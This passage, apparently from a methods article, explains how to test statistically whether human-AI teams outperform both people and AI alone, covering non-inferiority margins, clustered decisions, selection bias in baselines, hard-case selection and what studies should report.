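Non-inferiority is also slightly weaker than the lenient test. In a very large study, the interval for T − A might run from −0.8 to −0.2 points. The team would almost certainly be less accurate than the AI, but it would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point. A careful researcher would describe this team as "less than one point worse" than the AI, not as having matched it.

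### Showing that a team beats both

For the strict test, a study has to show that T is higher than H and that T is higher than A, each at the chosen significance level. Cancer researchers face the same problem when they ask whether two drugs work better together than either does alone. *Overcoming endocrine resistance due to reduced PTEN levels* used the min test, which compares the combination with each drug separately and takes the larger of the two p-values. The combination passes only if that larger p-value is significant.

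Researchers don't need to make each test stricter when a team must beat both of its members to succeed. That correction is normally needed because every extra test is another chance of a lucky success. Here, a team that isn't really better than both members is no better than at least one of them, so it can pass both tests only if the comparison with that member gives a false positive. If each test has a 2.5% false-positive rate, the chance of this is at most 2.5%. Guidance on drug trials from the FDA, the US medicines regulator, likewise requires no correction when a drug must succeed on every main outcome, because there is only one path to success.

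Dickson, Durrant and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases*, object that requiring a drug to pass tests on two outcomes makes the standard unfairly strict. If the outcomes are independent and the drug affects neither, it will pass both tests by luck only about once in 1,600 trials. They calculate that with two moderately correlated outcomes, researchers could relax the usual significance level from 0.05 to 0.219 and still keep the chance of a false success at 2.5%.

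Their calculation assumes that the drug has no effect. But a human-AI team is often far better than the person and about as good as the AI. Such a team is almost certain to pass the comparison with the person, so only the comparison with the AI protects against a false claim. At the relaxed level, that comparison would allow a false claim about 11% of the time. The FDA guidance rejects relaxing the level for a similar reason.

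Dickson and colleagues favour a single test of the average effect, but this doesn't suit human-AI teams either. The team reading heart traces outperformed its clinicians by more than it trailed its AI, so its average effect would be positive, even though it failed both tests.

The strict test has low power, so a study may easily miss a true success. Suppose a study is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the team's lead over its better member. If the AI is far more accurate than the person, the team's lead over the person is much larger and almost certain to be detected, so the chance of passing both comparisons stays close to 80%. If H and A are about equal, either comparison can fail. The chance of passing both would be 64% if the comparisons were independent, but it is about 69% with three separate groups of the same size, because both comparisons use the same T. The FDA guidance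 suggests planning for about 90% power on each comparison to keep the overall chance at 80% or more.

### A worked example

Of the seven clinical teams that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the inflammatory-lesion team came closest to matching a stronger AI. Its 4,480 decisions divide as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Team right | 3,260 | 339 |
| Team wrong | 360 | 521 |

Exactly one of the two was right in 699 decisions, and T − A is (339 − 360) / 4,480, or −0.47 percentage points. If the decisions are independent, the standard error is about √699 / 4,480, or 0.59 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −1.6 to +0.7 points.

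The team passes the non-inferiority test against the AI with a margin of 2 points but fails with a margin of 1 point, so someone who chose the margin after seeing the interval could get either result. The data don't show that the team beat the AI, since most of the interval is below zero. They do show augmentation, because the interval for the team's lead over the unaided clinicians is about 1.9 to 3.3 points on the same assumption.

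The study was also too small to test a 1-point margin. If the team and the AI were truly equal and disagreed this often, a study would need about 12,000 independent decisions for an 80% chance of passing.

### Many decisions, few clinicians and fewer cases

The decisions weren't independent, because about 150 clinicians each judged the same 30 cases. A clinician who is good at spotting the AI's mistakes will do so repeatedly, so we usually learn less from 30 decisions by one person than from one decision each by 30 people.

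A common approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per clinician and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 30, even a correlation of 0.05 multiplies the variance by 2.45 and makes the interval about 1.6 times as wide, running from about −2.3 to +1.3. The team would then fail even with the 2-point margin. The correlation could be smaller, because a stubborn clinician, for example, rejects more of the AI's wrong suggestions and more of its right ones, and these effects partly cancel out in T − A.

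The small number of cases is probably a bigger problem. The AI was simulated, and its accuracy of 80.8% is close to 24 right suggestions out of 30. If all the clinicians saw the same suggestion for a given case, the 339 decisions where the team was right and the AI wrong came from about six cases. On average, each of these cases put the team about 59 decisions ahead of the AI, while each case the AI got right put the team about 15 behind. Replacing one of the AI's right suggestions with a wrong one would move T − A by about 1.6 points, from −0.5 to +1.2. Adding cases would help with this, but recruiting another 150 clinicians would not.

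Goh and colleagues allowed for both problems with random effects for doctors and for cases, which let some doctors be better than others and some cases harder. That is one reason their interval is so wide. Another is that GPT-4's score came from only 25 answers, five for each case.

Other studies treat the AI's score as if it were exact. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared eight or nine participants' scores with a single figure for the AI. This is reasonable for a conclusion about the recordings in that study, but it leaves out the uncertainty about how the AI would do on new ones.

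### Picking the better agent after seeing the data

Studies often subtract the higher of the human-alone score (H) and the AI-alone score (A) from the team's score (T). This makes the team look worse than it is, because the higher score is more likely to have been inflated by chance.

Suppose a person and an AI are both truly 80% accurate, and a study measures each on a separate set of 100 cases. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, and the higher score will average about 82.3%. A team with a true accuracy of 81% beats both its members, but on average it will appear to fall 1.3 points short of the better one. This bias shrinks with more cases and is smaller if the person and the AI answer the same cases and tend to make the same mistakes. It also becomes negligible when one agent is clearly better, since luck then rarely changes which score is higher.

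The two-comparison approach avoids the problem because it tests T against both H and A without first choosing the better agent. Researchers can also use a pilot study to find out which agent is better and then measure both again on new cases. The rational baseline that Guo and colleagues use is an expected score, so the bias doesn't affect it unless researchers estimate the baseline from a small sample.

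The bias can be larger when researchers pick the better agent separately for each participant. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared each participant's final accuracy with the higher of the AI's accuracy, which was always 66%, and the participant's own initial accuracy. If someone with a true accuracy of 66% answers 20 questions, the higher of 66% and their score will average about 70%. Adding participants doesn't remove this bias, since it affects each of them. Because every AI had the same accuracy, the bias should be similar for all of them, so it probably had little effect on the study's main finding that teams gained more from AIs whose confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

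### Which human?

So far, H has been the accuracy of "the person", but a study with many participants has several ways to define it.

Studies usually use the average person as the human baseline. This suits an organisation that will give the AI to all its staff and wants to know the overall effect. But teams can, on average, beat both this baseline and the AI even if nobody using the AI does better than both the AI alone and their own unaided work. Suppose half the doctors are right 90% of the time, the other half 60%, and the AI 80%. If the stronger doctors ignore the AI and the weaker ones always follow it, the average rises from 75% to 85%, which is above the AI's 80%. The improvement comes entirely from each doctor using whichever is more accurate, their own judgement or the AI's.

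A study can test whether a team matched or beat the better agent by using each person's unaided score. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) did this with a game in which participants decided how much stock to order. People who worked with a language model scored 0.534 on average, while the better of the human-only and AI-only averages was 0.484, so the team led by 0.050. The researchers then built a second baseline by taking the higher of the AI's score and each human-only participant's score. Against this baseline, the lead averaged about 0.019 over the three versions of the game and was clearly above zero in only one. Part of the drop may be the bias of the maximum, because each person's score includes some luck and taking the higher score favors lucky results.

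The same paper estimates that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the version, did better with the AI than they or the AI would have done alone. All three confidence intervals excluded zero, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate is the largest gap between two distributions of scores. In a small sample, that gap is almost never zero, even if the true distributions are identical.

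The best person is a sensible baseline if a hospital could send every scan to its top specialist. But if researchers choose that person from the study's own results, the bias of the maximum severely inflates the baseline. If 20 doctors who are all truly 80% accurate each judge 100 cases, the top score will average about 87%. Researchers should identify the best person on one set of cases and measure that person's accuracy on another.

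A majority vote is usually more accurate than one person, as it was in the fact-checking study, and it can even change which agent is better. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions from several sources. On one set of 60 questions about deception, individuals were right 77.8% of the time, the AI 81.7% and the majority of the human raters 83.3%. A team that scored 82.5% would pass the strict test against individuals but fail even the lenient one against the majority. The AI's answer was itself the most common of 20 attempts, so there is a choice to make about A as well. The fairest human baseline is whoever will use the AI in practice, such as one doctor if a doctor will use it alone or a panel if a panel will.

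Studies also differ in which tools people have when they work "alone". In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the doctors working without AI could use the internet and medical reference works. In the inventory game, the "human alone" saw recommendations from a conventional ordering formula. Their scores are good baselines for deciding whether to add a language model, since people would have those tools anyway, but they aren't comparable with the score of someone who has no tools.

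### Practice and second looks

When people answer first and then revise, both the AI's suggestion and a second look at the case can affect the difference between H and T. Over a long study, people also get better at the task or grow tired. Guo and colleagues sketch an experiment in which 100 people per condition judge 20 defendants alone and then judge the same 20 with an AI. If accuracy rose by three points, some of the rise could come from seeing the profiles twice.

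A control group that answers twice without the AI would show how much answers change when people simply answer again. Its second answers are a fairer measure of human performance without the AI (H) than anyone's first answers. Researchers could instead divide the cases into two sets and have everyone judge one set alone and the other with the AI, randomising both the order and which set gets the AI.

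These precautions mostly protect the comparison with the person. But if users in daily work would see the AI's suggestion immediately and answer only once, giving participants a second look can also inflate the team's lead over the AI. Practice is less of a concern for that comparison if real users will be as experienced as the participants.

### Cases that are hard for the AI

Researchers often choose cases on which the AI does unusually badly, to give people more mistakes to correct. A team may match or beat the better agent on these cases but fall short on more typical ones, or when working with a better model. For example, if a team is right on 90% of the cases the AI gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, it beats the AI only when the AI's accuracy is below 75%.

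| Accuracy of the AI on the test cases (A) | Team (T) | T − A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |

If w is the share of the AI's mistakes that the team corrects and l is the share of the AI's right answers that the team replaces with wrong ones, the team beats the AI only when the AI's accuracy, A, is below w / (w + l), which is 75% here. For the inflammatory-lesion team, the break-even point is 79.9%, just under the AI's actual 80.8%. Readers can use w and l to estimate how the team would compare with the AI at a more realistic accuracy. The estimate will be rough, because people who see the AI fail half the time will probably trust it less than those who rarely see it fail.

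Selecting cases by the AI's confidence is more defensible than selecting its known mistakes, because an organisation can see the confidence before anyone knows the right answer. Xu and colleagues selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy on these questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, against 37.7% for the AI. Xu and colleagues describe this as surpassing the AI, but with 122 test questions, the 0.6-point lead amounts to less than one question. Even if the team and the AI had differed in whether they were right on only one question in ten, the 95% interval for the lead would extend more than five points either side.

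Passing on such a subset also doesn't show that a team would pass on the whole task. On the full test set of 952 questions, the AI scored 68.9%. The basic version of routing, which sent some questions to unaided people, scored 69.3%, a gain of about four questions. Xu and colleagues chose their confidence thresholds on one part of the data and measured accuracy on another, so the gain doesn't come from fitting the thresholds to the test questions.

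### What a study should report

Readers can apply either test, with their own margin and baseline, if a study reports the following:

- H, A and T on the same cases, with the numbers of people, cases and decisions behind each figure.
- T − H and T − A as two separate differences, with confidence intervals that allow for repeated people and repeated cases. A p-value is not enough, because readers can't check a margin against it.
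- The non-inferiority margin, the reason for it, and evidence that the researchers fixed it before seeing the data.
- How many cases fall into each of the eight patterns. If people saw the suggestion from the start, the four combinations of AI right or wrong and final answer right or wrong are enough for the comparison with the AI.
- Who "the human alone" was, what tools they had, and whether H is an individual's score or a vote. If several baselines are plausible, the result for each.
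- How the AI produced its answer, including the version of the model and whether it voted over several attempts.
- How the researchers chose the cases, and how accurate the AI is on an unselected sample.
- Whether people had a second look or gained practice between H and T, and how a control group changed without the AI.

The simplest way to provide most of this is to publish a table with one row per decision, listing the first answer, the suggestion, the final answer and the correct answer, along with anonymous codes for the person and the case. The counts for the inflammatory lesions are enough to calculate the first interval above, but they don't show who judged which case, so readers can't calculate from them how much wider the interval should be.
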